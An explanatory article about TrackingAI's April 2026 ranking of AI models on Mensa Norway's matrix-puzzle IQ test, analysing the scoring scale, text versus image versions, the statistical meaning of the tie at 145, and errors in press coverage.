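# TrackingAI's April 2026 Mensa Norway IQ ranking of AI models

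## What did TrackingAI report in April 2026?

TrackingAI, a website run by the journalist Maxim Lott, gives AI models IQ tests and political questionnaires and publishes the results. The models are mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. An IQ, or intelligence quotient, measures how well someone reasons compared with other people, with 100 as the average. The ranking that made news in April 2026 uses puzzles from an online self-test by Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of the high-IQ society Mensa. The test has 35 visual puzzles and a 25-minute limit. Mensa Norway says the result is an indication of general cognitive ability and warns that it is no substitute for a professional intelligence test.

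Grok-4.20 Expert Mode, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro (Vision) tied for first place in April 2026 with a score of 145. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 141. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026), a short summary of the ranking, placed Meta's Muse Spark close behind these without giving its score. A model from the French developer Mistral scored much lower, at 97. Pulse did not specify which model, and Mistral has several of very different sizes, so the score is a poor guide to how its best model would have done.

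### The IQ scale

An IQ score shows how a test result ranks within a population. Test makers give the test to a sample of people, set the average score at 100, and scale the results so that one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) equals 15 points. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, a fixed share of the population scores below any given IQ.

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People who score higher | Roughly one person in |
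|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1.0 | 16% | 6 |
| 130 | 2.0 | 2.3% | 44 |
| 136 | 2.4 | 0.8% | 120 |
| 141 | 2.7 | 0.31% | 320 |
| 145 | 3.0 | 0.13% | 740 |
| 150 | 3.3 | 0.04% | 2,300 |

The share of people covered by a four-point gap depends heavily on where it falls on the IQ scale. Someone who moves from 97 to 101 overtakes about a tenth of the population, but the gap between Gemini's 141 and the two leaders' 145 spans less than 0.2% of people. That gap still looks large in terms of rarity, since human scores above 145 are less than half as common as scores above 141.

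The two leading models scored 145, the maximum that Mensa Norway reports to human test-takers, whose scores range from 85 to 145. TrackingAI's scale for the same test goes up to 151.

### Who runs TrackingAI, and why

The site began as a project about politics. Lott writes in *About TrackingAI* that he built it to let anyone see the current political opinions and biases of AI chatbots, and he credits the earlier work of David Rozado, who had produced snapshots of where chatbots fell on a political map. In his original 2023 write-up, Lott described every major chatbot of the time as economically left-wing. He also planned to add an IQ test. He now hopes the site will help people choose among AI tools and let developers notice changes in their own models.

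TrackingAI is a side project with no laboratory or university behind it. Lott says in *Frequently Asked Questions* that his main job is executive producer of Stossel TV. He also launched ElectionBettingOdds.com and publishes data analysis in a newsletter, Maximum Truth. He paid to create TrackingAI himself, hired a computer science graduate, Hans FZ Lorenzana, to build it, and asks people who want to support it to subscribe to the newsletter. By his account, no AI company paid for the site, which counts in its favour. Lott does not present the test as psychometric research. He says the scores describe performance on the selected questions and do not guarantee performance on other tasks.

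The ranking is a live page. TrackingAI tests more than 30 models each week, according to *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易). Each model's score is normally the average of up to seven of its most recent runs, though a newly added model may have only one or two. A copied ranking can therefore become outdated after a few more runs, even if the models haven't changed.

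### From a live page to a headline

Visual Capitalist, a publisher of data graphics, turned such a snapshot into a chart for "AI Week", a series sponsored by the company Terzo. The accompanying post on Visual Capitalist's platform, Voronoi (2026), opened with how close the top models' scores were, then gave the tie at 145. Its one comparison with the past was to the 2025 results, in which OpenAI's o3 had come first with 135 and a vision version of its GPT-4o had scored only 63.

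That baseline of 135 came from an earlier chart in the same style. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) ranked 24 models in June 2025, with o3 on top, Anthropic's Claude-4 Sonnet at 127 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 126. The two charts suggest a rise of ten points in under a year, which Pulse called a "massive leap" that illustrated "exponential growth" in pattern recognition. Two data points are not enough to show that growth was exponential. By December, Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* (2025) listed GPT-5.2 Pro (Vision) at 135 on the same test and ranked it behind the text-only version. The top score had therefore passed 135 before the end of 2025, so the ten-point rise overstates the gain between then and April 2026.

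The technology news site VentureBeat (2026) repeated the tie and the score of 141 in May, and quoted Visual Capitalist on "how compressed the top of the leaderboard has become". Its article was mainly about a different site, AI IQ, where the engineer Ryan Shea publishes estimated IQs for more than 50 models. Shea converts the models' results on 12 existing AI benchmarks into a number on the IQ scale, rather than giving them an IQ test. His figures are lower than TrackingAI's, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 131, for example, instead of 141. An "AI IQ" reported in the news could come from either site.

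VentureBeat wrote of "GPT 5.4 Pro" and "Gemini 3.1 Pro", leaving out the labels "Vision" and "Preview", which identify what Lott tested.

### What the names stand for

xAI released Grok 4.20 in stages. APIYI, a reseller of access to AI models, dates the beta version on xAI's website to 17 February 2026 and the versions for software developers to 9 and 10 March. The main new feature was a multi-agent system, in which several copies of a model work together on one problem. LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Launched With Multi-Agent Architecture for Deeper Reasoning* (2026) quotes the announcement: "Four independent agents analyze your question, debate each other". Paying subscribers got this system. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported that developers could choose among a version that reasons before it answers, one that does not, and a multi-agent one.

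It is unclear whether "Expert Mode" used the four agents. A beta-period guide by APIYI, a reseller, lists Expert as a separate choice in Grok's menu and describes it as a single model that works through a long chain of reasoning, slower than Fast mode but quicker than the four agents. The guide is weak evidence, and xAI may have rearranged the menu by April. But Analytics Vidhya's list from December 2025 already included a "Grok 4 Expert Mode", before Grok 4.20 and its four-agent system existed. It is therefore more likely that the joint leader was a single model reasoning for a long time, without the four agents.

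GPT-5.4 Pro came out on 5 March 2026, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI presented GPT-5.4 as its most capable and efficient model for professional work, and the Pro version uses more computation for each answer. When Meta launched Muse Spark, it named "GPT Pro" and Google's "Gemini Deep Think" in a technical post as examples of leading models' "extreme reasoning modes" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

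Lott adds the label "Vision", which isn't part of OpenAI's product name, to entries that receive the puzzles as images. Other entries receive a written description of each puzzle. He tracks the two kinds separately even when the model is the same, so GPT-5.4 Pro could hold two places in the ranking with different scores. The Grok entry has no "Vision" label, which suggests that it worked from text. If so, the two joint leaders scored 145 on different forms of the questions.

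Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dates from 19 February 2026, according to the benchmark aggregator AI Stats. Google uses "Preview" for a model that it has opened to users before declaring it final, not for one that uses extra computation. Its counterpart to GPT Pro is Deep Think, a separate mode. The third-place model was therefore Google's ordinary top model, which does reason before it answers, while the other two were OpenAI's high-computation version and a Grok mode built for long reasoning. The four-point gap is weak evidence of which company had the better underlying model, because the three products probably used quite different amounts of computation on each puzzle.

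The newcomer was Muse Spark, which Meta released on 8 April 2026, so a ranking that includes it cannot be older than that. AI Stats also lists a "Contemplating" version with the same release date. Pulse's summary lists only "Meta Muse Spark", so it doesn't show which version Lott tested.

All of these products have since had successors. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, and Muse Spark 1.1 within two days of it (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). By late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) was comparing GPT-6 Astra with Gemini 4 Argon.

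### A score of 150 in the same month

In the first week of April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro led the same leaderboard alone with a score of 150, five points above the tie at 145 and ahead of every Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Grok model. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* treated the score as a signal for financial markets and compared it with the 136 that o3 had scored a year before. The date comes from Coinlive (2026), which repeated the story, and is consistent with CryptoSlate's article, which mentions an upcoming economic release due on 8 April.

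CryptoSlate wrote "GPT-5.4 Pro", while the later chart has "GPT-5.4 Pro (Vision)". In the first days of April, TrackingAI showed one clear leader at 150, while Visual Capitalist's chart, based on the same website and test, showed a tie at 145. The score reported for o3 also varied by date. CryptoSlate had it at 136 in April 2025, and the Voronoi chart had it at 135 that June. A claim about the "highest AI IQ" therefore needs a date and the full name of the entry before anyone can check it. By September 2026, the top score was 151, shared by two newer models.

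## What does the test ask, and how is it given to an AI?

Every question on the public test is a matrix puzzle, a grid of nine boxes in which eight contain shapes and one is empty. The test-taker picks which of six options, A to F, completes the pattern. John C. Raven introduced such puzzles in 1938 in Raven's Progressive Matrices. Psychologists use these puzzles to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to find relations and solve unfamiliar problems without relying on prior knowledge.

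Mensa Norway explains one example before the test begins. All the shapes in the example's grid are black and each row repeats a single shape, so the missing shape must be black and match its row. The 35 puzzles that follow have no explanations and get steadily harder. Each correct answer earns one point, however hard the puzzle. There is no penalty for wrong answers, so Mensa Norway advises people to guess when they are unsure. Someone who guessed every answer would get almost six right on average. The time limit is 25 minutes, or about 43 seconds per puzzle, and finishing early earns no bonus.

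Olav Hoel Dørum wrote the questions and the scoring, and Tedd Hansen built the software. Mensa International, the umbrella organisation for the national Mensa groups, credits them both on its site, which offers the test in 11 languages as the "Mensa IQ Challenge". Mensa International describes the challenge as entertainment and says that a score does not qualify anyone for membership. Joining Mensa Norway requires a score in the top 2% of the population on a supervised test. Mensa Norway's *IQ testing* describes the home test as similar to the supervised one and suitable for practice, but not authorised. When o3 scored 136 on the home test in April 2025, CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that the model had exceeded the threshold for entry into Mensa Norway, which the score did, although results from this test do not count for entry.

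### A worked puzzle

The puzzle below has the same form as those on the test but does not come from it. It combines two rules, as harder matrix puzzles often do.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ↑ ● | → ▲ | ↓ ■ |
| Row 2 | ← ■ | ↑ ● | → ▲ |
| Row 3 | → ● ■ | ↓ ▲ ● | ? |

| A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ← ■ | ↓ ■ ▲ | ← ● ▲ | ← ■ ▲ | → ■ ▲ | ← ● ■ ▲ |

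It helps to start with only the arrows. In row 1 they point up, right and down, so the arrow makes a quarter-turn clockwise from each box to the next. In row 2 they point left, up and right, which is the same turn. Row 3 starts with right and down, so the missing arrow must point left, which rules out B and E.

In each column, the bottom box contains the small shapes from the two boxes above it. Column 1 has a circle, then a square, then both. Column 2 has a triangle, then a circle, then both. Column 3 has a square and then a triangle, so the missing box needs both. Only D has these two shapes and an arrow pointing left.

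Most wrong options match a particular mistake. Someone who chose E found the column rule but turned the arrow the wrong way, and someone who chose A copied the top shape without adding the middle one. A solver who finds only one of the two rules can rule out some options but still has to guess.

### From pictures to words

In early 2024, Lott first gave AI models matrix puzzles as images, and they all failed. He noticed from GPT-4's answers that it sometimes reasoned correctly but got the answer wrong because it had misread the picture. He wanted to know how much of the failure came from misreading the images rather than from poor reasoning.

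In March 2024 Lott therefore described all 35 Mensa Norway puzzles in words, aiming to be precise enough that a smart blind person could, in theory, draw them accurately. GPT-4, which had done too badly on the images to get a score, averaged 13 correct answers out of 35 over two attempts with the descriptions. That gave it an IQ of about 85, the lowest score that Mensa Norway reports. Lott's suspicion about the images was at least partly correct, although GPT-4 still got most of the puzzles wrong without them.

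Written to Lott's standard, the worked puzzle might read like this:

> The puzzle is a grid of three rows and three columns. Every box but the last contains an arrow with one or two small black shapes to its right.  
> Row 1: an arrow pointing up, with a circle; an arrow pointing right, with a triangle; an arrow pointing down, with a square.  
> Row 2: an arrow pointing left, with a square; an arrow pointing up, with a circle; an arrow pointing right, with a triangle.  
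> Row 3: an arrow pointing right, with a circle and a square; an arrow pointing down, with a triangle and a circle; an empty box.

The six options would follow in the same style, and the model would answer with a letter.

### How much the wording gives away

A solver who sees the picture has to decide what the parts of each box are, and whether their size, shading, position, number or direction matters. A solver who reads "an arrow pointing up" can skip most of these decisions, because the phrase separates the arrow from the shape beside it and gives the arrow's direction, the only thing about it that changes.

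Lott's standard ensures that a description is complete, but it can still reveal too much. A blind person could also draw the first arrow from "a vertical line with two short lines sloping down from its top end". A model given eight descriptions like that would first have to work out that they all show the same figure in different positions. "The arrow has made a quarter-turn clockwise" would be just as easy to draw from, but it states the rule outright. Two careful writers could therefore meet the standard with tests of quite different difficulty.

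Other researchers who put matrix puzzles into words have made similar choices. One option in Digital Twin Simulation's *Cognitive tests wave 1*, part of a research dataset, reads "Right-pointing triangle (top black, bottom white), square below". A reader learns from this that direction, shading and the position of the small square may matter. Taylor Webb and colleagues turned the puzzles into grids of digits by replacing each visual element with symbols for attributes such as its type, size and colour. According to *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026), this conversion "arguably" preserves the need to find rules that connect the boxes. However, the solver no longer has to work out what is in the boxes.

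Describing the puzzle in words also makes some shortcuts easier. The description above mentions a circle four times in the grid, and a triangle and a square three times each. A solver could guess that the missing box evens out the numbers, and would get the right pair of shapes without noticing any addition. Four of the six answer options have an arrow pointing left, and a square with a triangle is the most common combination of shapes, so someone who picked the most common features would choose D without looking at the grid. Both shortcuts also work on the picture, but a language model given the text only needs to count words.

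*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models took shortcuts of this sort. The researchers used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. In the text version, numbers stand for the colours. The researchers asked each model for its rule as well as its answer. For one puzzle whose rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size and then by colour number, although the numbers were arbitrary labels. About 27% of o3's correct answers on text came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of correct answers from people. But the people worked from images, and nobody has tested whether they would take the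 same shortcuts with text.

There is also evidence that text is not easier for everyone. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave nine people matrix puzzles written as strings of symbols, with eight options each. They got 43% right, while people in an earlier study averaged 81% on image puzzles. The two groups solved different puzzles, and strings of symbols are harder to read than Lott's sentences, so the difference doesn't reliably measure the effect of using text instead of images. But it is plausible that people find patterns more easily in images than in text.

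The same researchers gave ten models hints about which patterns to look for, and found no significant average improvement on either text or images. Naming the kind of pattern may help a model less than one would expect. A description divides the picture into parts and labels them correctly, which the hints did not do.

The text version is a sensible way to test Lott's original question, which was whether a model can reason about a puzzle once it knows what the puzzle contains. It is less suitable for comparing models with people, because the human test-takers had to interpret the pictures themselves.

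### Scores from text and from images

For the first two years, vision versions were at a serious disadvantage because the model had to recognise the shapes itself. In April 2025, CryptoSlate reported that OpenAI's o1 Pro scored 122 on text and 86 on images. The gap was smaller on TrackingAI's private offline test, where it scored 107 on text and 97 on images. TrackingAI's June 2025 figures include seven models with both versions, and the text version of each scored higher than the vision version.

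| Model | Date | Text | Images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 Pro | April 2025 | 122 | 86 | −36 |
| o3 | June 2025 | 133 | 86 | −47 |
| Gemini Pro | June 2025 | 124 | 96 | −28 |
| Claude-4 Opus | June 2025 | 118 | 80 | −38 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | June 2025 | 118 | 97 | −21 |
| Grok-3 Think | June 2025 | 111 | 62 | −49 |
| o1 Pro | June 2025 | 102 | 79 | −23 |
| GPT-4o | June 2025 | 91 | 63 | −28 |
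| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 133 | 145 | +12 |

Lott calculates that picking answer letters at random gives an IQ of about 63.5 on this test, so GPT-4o and Grok-3 Think did no better than chance on the images.

If both entries in a pair are the same model, they have had the same training and differ only in how they receive the puzzle. News coverage has sometimes misread these pairs as a comparison of two types of model. Voronoi called the top ten entries of June 2025 "text-only models", although several of them, including o3, could also process images. CryptoSlate suggested that some ways of training models on images might make their reasoning less efficient, but that cannot explain a gap between two entries for the same model. CryptoSlate also expected o3 to break the pattern because it interpreted images much better than earlier models, but two months later o3 had one of the widest gaps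 in TrackingAI's figures.

Researchers have found the same weakness on other puzzles. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that the image-reading version of GPT-4 did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only version. *Embers of autoregression in the latest o1 model* (Understanding AI) described problems that o1 could solve in words but not as a diagram or photograph. Beger and colleagues measured a much larger drop for o3, which, with a medium amount of reasoning, solved 77.1% of the ConceptARC puzzles from text and 5.6% from images. People solved 73% from images.

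Beger and colleagues also found that o3 sometimes identified the intended rule but failed to produce the right grid. When it could write and run Python code, its accuracy on images rose to 29.2%, while it stated the intended rule in 40.0% of cases. The models often misjudged how many rows and columns a grid had, and used image-processing code to compensate. Lott had noticed much the same in GPT-4. On the Mensa Norway test, a model only has to choose a letter, so it can misread part of a picture and still answer correctly. This may be why the gap there was less extreme.

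### Why did GPT-5.5 Pro do better on images?

The gap had narrowed by the end of 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro's vision version ranked just behind its text version. In the April 2026 tie, GPT-5.4 Pro was represented by its vision version. If its text version was in the same ranking, it must have scored 145 or less at that point. Later that month, GPT-5.5 Pro reportedly scored 133 on text and 145 on images.

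Better image recognition is the obvious explanation for most of this change. OpenAI's best image score rose from 86 in the June 2025 figures to 145 ten months later. But a model that read every image perfectly would have the same information as one that read a perfect description. Better vision alone can close the gap between image and text scores, but for image scores to be higher, the text version must have some disadvantage of its own.

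The descriptions may be that disadvantage. Lott made them from pictures, and some patterns that are clear at a glance, such as overlapping lines that cancel out, take many words to explain. An ambiguous sentence could make the text version lose a point that the vision version gets easily. But if Grok-4.20 Expert Mode worked from the descriptions, as seems likely, they contain enough information for a score well above 133, which limits how much this disadvantage can explain.

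Studies that still find an advantage for text do not settle the matter. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (November 2026) reports that Gemini-3.6-Flash scored 82.0% on a set of difficult problems given as text and 77.8% on the same problems given as images. The researchers had made the images from written problems, so the model had to read the text from a picture and got no extra information from it. A matrix puzzle, however, starts as a picture and can lose something when someone puts it into words. Haznitrama and colleagues did use matrix puzzles, and their models also did better on text. But they tested older models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used different puzzles for text and images.

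Models taking the vision version might also benefit from familiarity, because they receive the same images that anyone can find online, while the descriptions are in Lott's own words. But in the one available comparison, from April 2025, o1 Pro scored lower on the public images (86) than on the private ones (97). o1 Pro was much worse at reading images than GPT-5.5 Pro, so the result may not apply to the newer model.

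Chance could also account for the whole difference. GPT-5.5 Pro came out a week before the end of April, so the scores reported that month probably came from one or two runs. Lott found that each question was worth about three IQ points at the lower end of the scale. If the same held higher up, a 12-point difference would be about four questions. Scores for single entries have changed by similar amounts. Claude-4 Sonnet scored 127 in Voronoi's chart of 5 June 2025 and 118 in TrackingAI's figures eight days later. The text version of o1 Pro fell from 122 to 102 between April and June 2025.

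Images therefore no longer seem to be much of a handicap for OpenAI's strongest models, but it is too early to say that they are an advantage. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) gave models the same material as text and as an image. In one condition, it told the model to write out the text in the image before solving the problem, which helps separate reading errors from reasoning errors. Lott could similarly ask the vision version to describe each puzzle first. If the description was accurate and the answer still wrong, the problem would be in the reasoning.

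### How TrackingAI runs the test

Lott gave each model the test twice in March 2024 and averaged the results to reduce the effect of luck. By April 2025, TrackingAI had moved to its seven-run rolling average. CryptoSlate pointed out that the site did not publish a standard deviation or confidence interval with the average, so readers could not see how much a model's results varied from run to run. GPT-5.4 Pro had been out for only about a month when its score was 150, so with weekly testing that score could include no more than about five runs, rather than the full seven.

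Averaging is useful because models do not answer consistently. Beger and colleagues ran three models three times each on 48 ConceptARC puzzles. Overall accuracy hardly changed between runs, but the rules the models gave for individual puzzles did. The models gave the same type of rule (intended, unintended or incorrect) all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles. A model can therefore get a similar score in each run while answering different puzzles correctly.

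The most detailed press account of the procedure seems to describe the wrong test. CryptoSlate wrote that TrackingAI gives each model a statement with four possible responses, from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and asks it to choose one and justify the choice in two to five sentences. If the model refuses, TrackingAI repeats the prompt up to ten times, records the latest successful response and notes the refusals separately. This description doesn't fit a matrix puzzle, which has six shapes to choose from and no statement to agree with. CryptoSlate probably took it from the site's political questionnaires, which Lott started the site with and which use this format.

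Lott may use the same ten attempts when a model refuses to answer a puzzle, but CryptoSlate's account is not good evidence that he does. The rule could affect scores, because counting a refusal as a wrong answer would lower the score of a model that could have solved the puzzle. Asking again lets the model give one answer, as a human test-taker normally would.

There is no sign that the models have to finish within 25 minutes, and CryptoSlate listed their unlimited processing speed among the differences from human test conditions. The amount of reasoning a model does probably matters more than the time limit. In Beger and colleagues' experiments, raising o3's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its accuracy on text from 68.3% to 77.1%, but did not help with images unless the model could also run code. More reasoning can also lower scores. When Haznitrama and colleagues switched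 off reasoning in four models, the models did better on multiple-choice matrix puzzles in text form. The researchers thought that long chains of reasoning had led the models towards the wrong options. "Pro" or "Expert" modes are likely, but not certain, to have an advantage on the Mensa Norway test.

It is also unclear whether TrackingAI lets models use tools. Running Python barely changed o3's accuracy on text, from 77.1% to 75.6%, but improved its accuracy on images fivefold. Vision scores are not comparable between a model that can enlarge and measure parts of the picture with code and one that can only look at it. Web search would be a bigger problem, since a model could look for the answers to a public test.

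The exact wording of the prompts is also unclear. In April 2026 CryptoSlate still listed prompt structure and reproducibility among the open questions about the site. Small changes in format can have large effects, raising some models' scores and lowering others'. A study covered by PsyPost found that the performance of commercial and open-source models on traditional IQ tests varied widely with the format of the questions. When Haznitrama and colleagues removed the options from their text puzzles and had models write their own answers, GPT-5 improved from 54.0% to 60.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56.0% to 38.5%. On a 35-question test, that would mean about two more correct answers for GPT-5 and six fewer for Claude, enough to reverse their order.

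## What does a score of 145 mean, and what does the tie show?

A model's score on the public test starts as a number of correct answers out of 35. When Lott tested GPT-4, 13 correct answers gave an IQ of 85, and each question was worth about three points in that part of the scale. If the steps stay the same size all the way up, the conversion is:

> IQ ≈ 85 + 3 × (correct answers − 13)

A September 2024 result provides a check on the formula above. OpenAI's o1 got 25 questions right, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. The formula converts that to 121, and the newsletter What's brewing in AI put o1's score at 120. Each additional correct answer therefore seems to add about three points, at least up to 25 correct answers.

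Lott continued the three-point steps below 85, where Mensa Norway's own scale stops, so he could also rank models that did worse than GPT-4. Random guessing gives the extended scale a natural bottom. With six options per puzzle, a program that picks letters at random averages 35 ÷ 6, or 5.83, correct answers. That is 7.17 fewer than the 13 needed to score 85, so its score is 85 − 3 × 7.17, or about 63.5.

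Luck moves a random guesser's score by six or seven points in a typical run, but rarely by much more. Only about one guesser in 340 would get 13 or more answers right and reach 85. A score of 85 is therefore good evidence that a model understood some of the puzzles, but a score in the low 60s is no evidence of reasoning. Voronoi's *The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026) compares GPT-4o's 63 with the leaders' 145, but a score that low is little evidence of how GPT-4o would have done on puzzles it could see properly.

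### Was 145 the highest possible score?

A test's ceiling is the highest score it can give. Two people who both reach the ceiling may differ a great deal in ability, but the test cannot measure the difference. Mensa Norway's scale for people ends at 145, so the tie in April 2026 could just mean that both models reached the ceiling.

If TrackingAI kept to the official limit, an average of 145 would require a top score on almost every run. But Lott may have extended the scale upwards the same way he extended it downwards. A perfect paper would then score 85 + 3 × 22, or 151, and a score of 145 would mean 33 correct answers. The table compares this extended scale with one that spreads the official range evenly, from 85 for 13 correct answers to 145 for all 35.

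| Correct answers | Extended in three-point steps | Spread evenly up to 145 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 85 | 85 |
| 25 | 121 | 118 |
| 31 | 139 | 134 |
| 32 | 142 | 137 |
| 33 | 145 | 140 |
| 34 | 148 | 142 |
| 35 | 151 | 145 |

Both columns are inferences from published scores, not figures from a TrackingAI scoring table. However, the evidence for the extended scale is strong. Analytics Vidhya listed GPT-5.2 Pro at 147 in December 2025, and CryptoSlate reported 150 for GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026. Neither score is possible on a scale that ends at 145. The top score in September 2026 was 151, which is what the formula gives for 35 correct answers, and NetEase's headline described it as full marks.

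The two leaders in April probably hadn't reached the test's ceiling, since they averaged about two mistakes per run and a better model could have scored higher. The two newer models that tied for first in September scored 151, which no model could beat. Their tie shows only that the test had become too easy to separate them.

The extended scale also explains the score of 150. No single run can produce it, because 34 correct answers give 148 and 35 give 151, so it must be an average of several runs. GPT-5.4 Pro could have had at most five runs by then. Over five runs, one wrong answer gives an average of 150.4 and two give 149.8, both of which round to 150. If GPT-5.4 Pro, the model that CryptoSlate wrote about, did take the test five times, it had made one or two mistakes in 175 answers. A score of 145 over five runs corresponds to about ten mistakes.

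People and models can therefore get different IQs for the same answers. A person who solves all 35 puzzles gets 145 from Mensa Norway, while a model that does so gets 151 from TrackingAI. A person's score for 33 correct answers depends on how Mensa Norway spaces its scores near the top. It could be 145, if the official steps are also three points and everything above 33 counts as 145, or about 140, if the steps are slightly smaller. One test-taker posted an official score of 142 in *Relationship between IQ and rating* (Nagadon, 2021), a thread on the programming-contest site Codeforces. That score doesn't show which spacing is right, because 142 appears in both columns of the table, for 32 correct answers in one and 34 in the other. The models' 145 could therefore be up to five points higher than a person would have got for the same answers.

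### A lead of one or two puzzles

The four-point gap between the leaders and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview equals 1.3 puzzles per run on the extended scale and 1.5 on the evenly spread scale. Gemini's 141 means an average of about 31.7 correct answers, compared with 33 for the two leaders.

Small differences of this kind are normal at the top of an IQ test. *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests*, a page on gwern.net about tests for very high scorers, notes that the five points between 145 and 150 may come down to one or two questions. On TrackingAI's scale, they equal 1.7 questions. Each additional correct answer at this level roughly doubles the apparent rarity of the score, from one person in about 740 at 145 to one in about 1,500 at 148 and one in about 3,000 at 151.

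A model can get an extra puzzle right by guessing. If it can solve 32 of the puzzles and picks at random among the six options for the other three, it has a 42% chance of getting at least one of them right and scoring 145 or more. If it can narrow each of the three down to two options, as it could by finding one of a puzzle's two rules, the chance rises to 88%.

Voronoi's comment on the ranking said that the smartest models were now "clustered tightly at the top". Any model that answers at least 31 of the 35 puzzles correctly scores between 139 and 151, so even quite unequal models would cluster this tightly if the test were too easy for all of them. Harder puzzles would be needed to find out whether the leading companies' models really have become more alike.

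### How much would the scores change with other puzzles?

The 35 puzzles are a small sample of all possible matrix puzzles. Most readers want to know how well a model solves such puzzles in general, not just these 35. A single score looks like a more precise measure of that ability than it is.

A model with 33 correct answers out of 35 has a success rate of 94.3%. If it had the same chance on each puzzle in a fresh set of 35, the standard deviation of its number of correct answers would be:

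> √(35 × 0.943 × 0.057) ≈ 1.4 puzzles

At three points per puzzle, that is about 4 IQ points, as large as the lead over Gemini. On about three-quarters of such sets, the model would answer 32, 33 or 34 puzzles correctly and score between 142 and 148. On the rest, the same model would score outside that range.

This calculation treats every puzzle as equally hard, but the real ones get harder towards the end, which makes the result somewhat more predictable. If the model were certain to solve the 30 easiest puzzles and had a 60% chance on each of the other five, it would still average 33 correct answers, but the standard deviation would fall from about 4 points to 3.3. That is still more than half the size of the lead.

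A model that solves 92% of such puzzles in the long run has about a 5% chance of getting 35 in a row right, so at 95% confidence, a score of 35 out of 35 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 92%. A model with that rate would average 32 correct answers, for an IQ of about 142. One run at 151 therefore does not prove that a model is better than one that scored 145.

The same method gives a rough idea of how secure the April ranking's order was. If the published scores were exactly right, one of the leaders would solve 33 out of 35 such puzzles on average and Gemini would solve 31.7. If each then took a separate new set of puzzles, Gemini would come out ahead about 20% of the time, and the two would tie about 16% of the time. Gemini's chance of coming out ahead would be lower if both took the same new set and tended to fail on the same puzzles. The leaders were therefore more likely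 than not to be better at these puzzles than Gemini, but the evidence was modest.

### Why more runs do not solve the problem

TrackingAI averages the results of seven runs, which evens out one kind of luck, since a model may guess correctly one week and wrongly the next.

But every run uses the same 35 puzzles. A model that always solved the same 33 and failed the same two would score 145 seven times in a row, and the result would look extremely precise. The two puzzles it failed might both use a rule it cannot handle, in which overlapping lines cancel out. Another test that is equally hard for people might include five puzzles with that rule, or none, and the seven identical scores don't show how the model would do on either.

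The seven runs repeat the same 35 puzzles, so counting them as 245 separate questions would wrongly shrink the standard deviation from about 4 points to 1.6 and make the lead over Gemini look far more secure than it was. CryptoSlate noted that TrackingAI did not publish a standard deviation, but that figure would show only how consistent a model is between runs, not how far its score depends on the choice of puzzles. Lott would have to use different puzzles, or more of them, to measure that.

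### What does the tie show?

The tie shows that Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT-5.4 Pro (Vision) made about the same number of mistakes on this test, roughly two per run, but not necessarily the same mistakes. Grok probably read descriptions of the puzzles while GPT-5.4 Pro looked at the pictures, so Grok may have failed on an awkward sentence and GPT-5.4 Pro on a small detail in a drawing. The two may also differ in consistency, since a model that gets 33 right every time has the same average as one that alternates between 31 and 35.

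Ties are to be expected in this part of the scale, since a single run has only a few possible results. Two models that each solve 33 out of 35 similar puzzles on average would get the same score on one run about 21% of the time. The chance is almost as high for models that are not equally good:

| Average correct answers | Difference in IQ points | Chance of a tie on one run |
|---|---|---|
| 33 and 33 | 0 | 21% |
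| 33 and 32 | 3 | 17% |
| 33 and 30 | 9 | 8% |

These figures assume a fresh set of puzzles for each model, all equally hard. Averaging several runs would make exact ties less common in all three cases. Still, the figures show that a tie is evidence against a difference as large as nine points, because models that far apart would seldom tie. A tie barely helps to decide whether two models are equal or three points apart.

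Calling the two models "equally intelligent" in a headline therefore goes too far, even if the claim is only about matrix puzzles. An accurate claim would be that the test showed no difference between them.

### Does a score of 145 beat 99.9% of people?

News coverage often translates these scores into the percentage of people with lower IQs. CryptoSlate wrote that GPT-5.4 Pro's 150 was higher than the IQ of 99.96% of people. Analytics Vidhya quoted a tweet by Derya Unutmaz, who wrote that "less than 1 in 1000 people" have the intelligence that GPT-5.2 Pro showed with its 147. Both figures match the bell curve for IQ, on which 145 is higher than 99.87% of people.

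Other figures in the coverage do not fit the curve. CryptoSlate put o3's score of 136 above about 98% of people, but on the curve it is above 99.2%. CryptoSlate probably used 98% because it is Mensa's entry threshold. Analytics Vidhya also gave 98% for a score of 126, which is above only about 96% of people.

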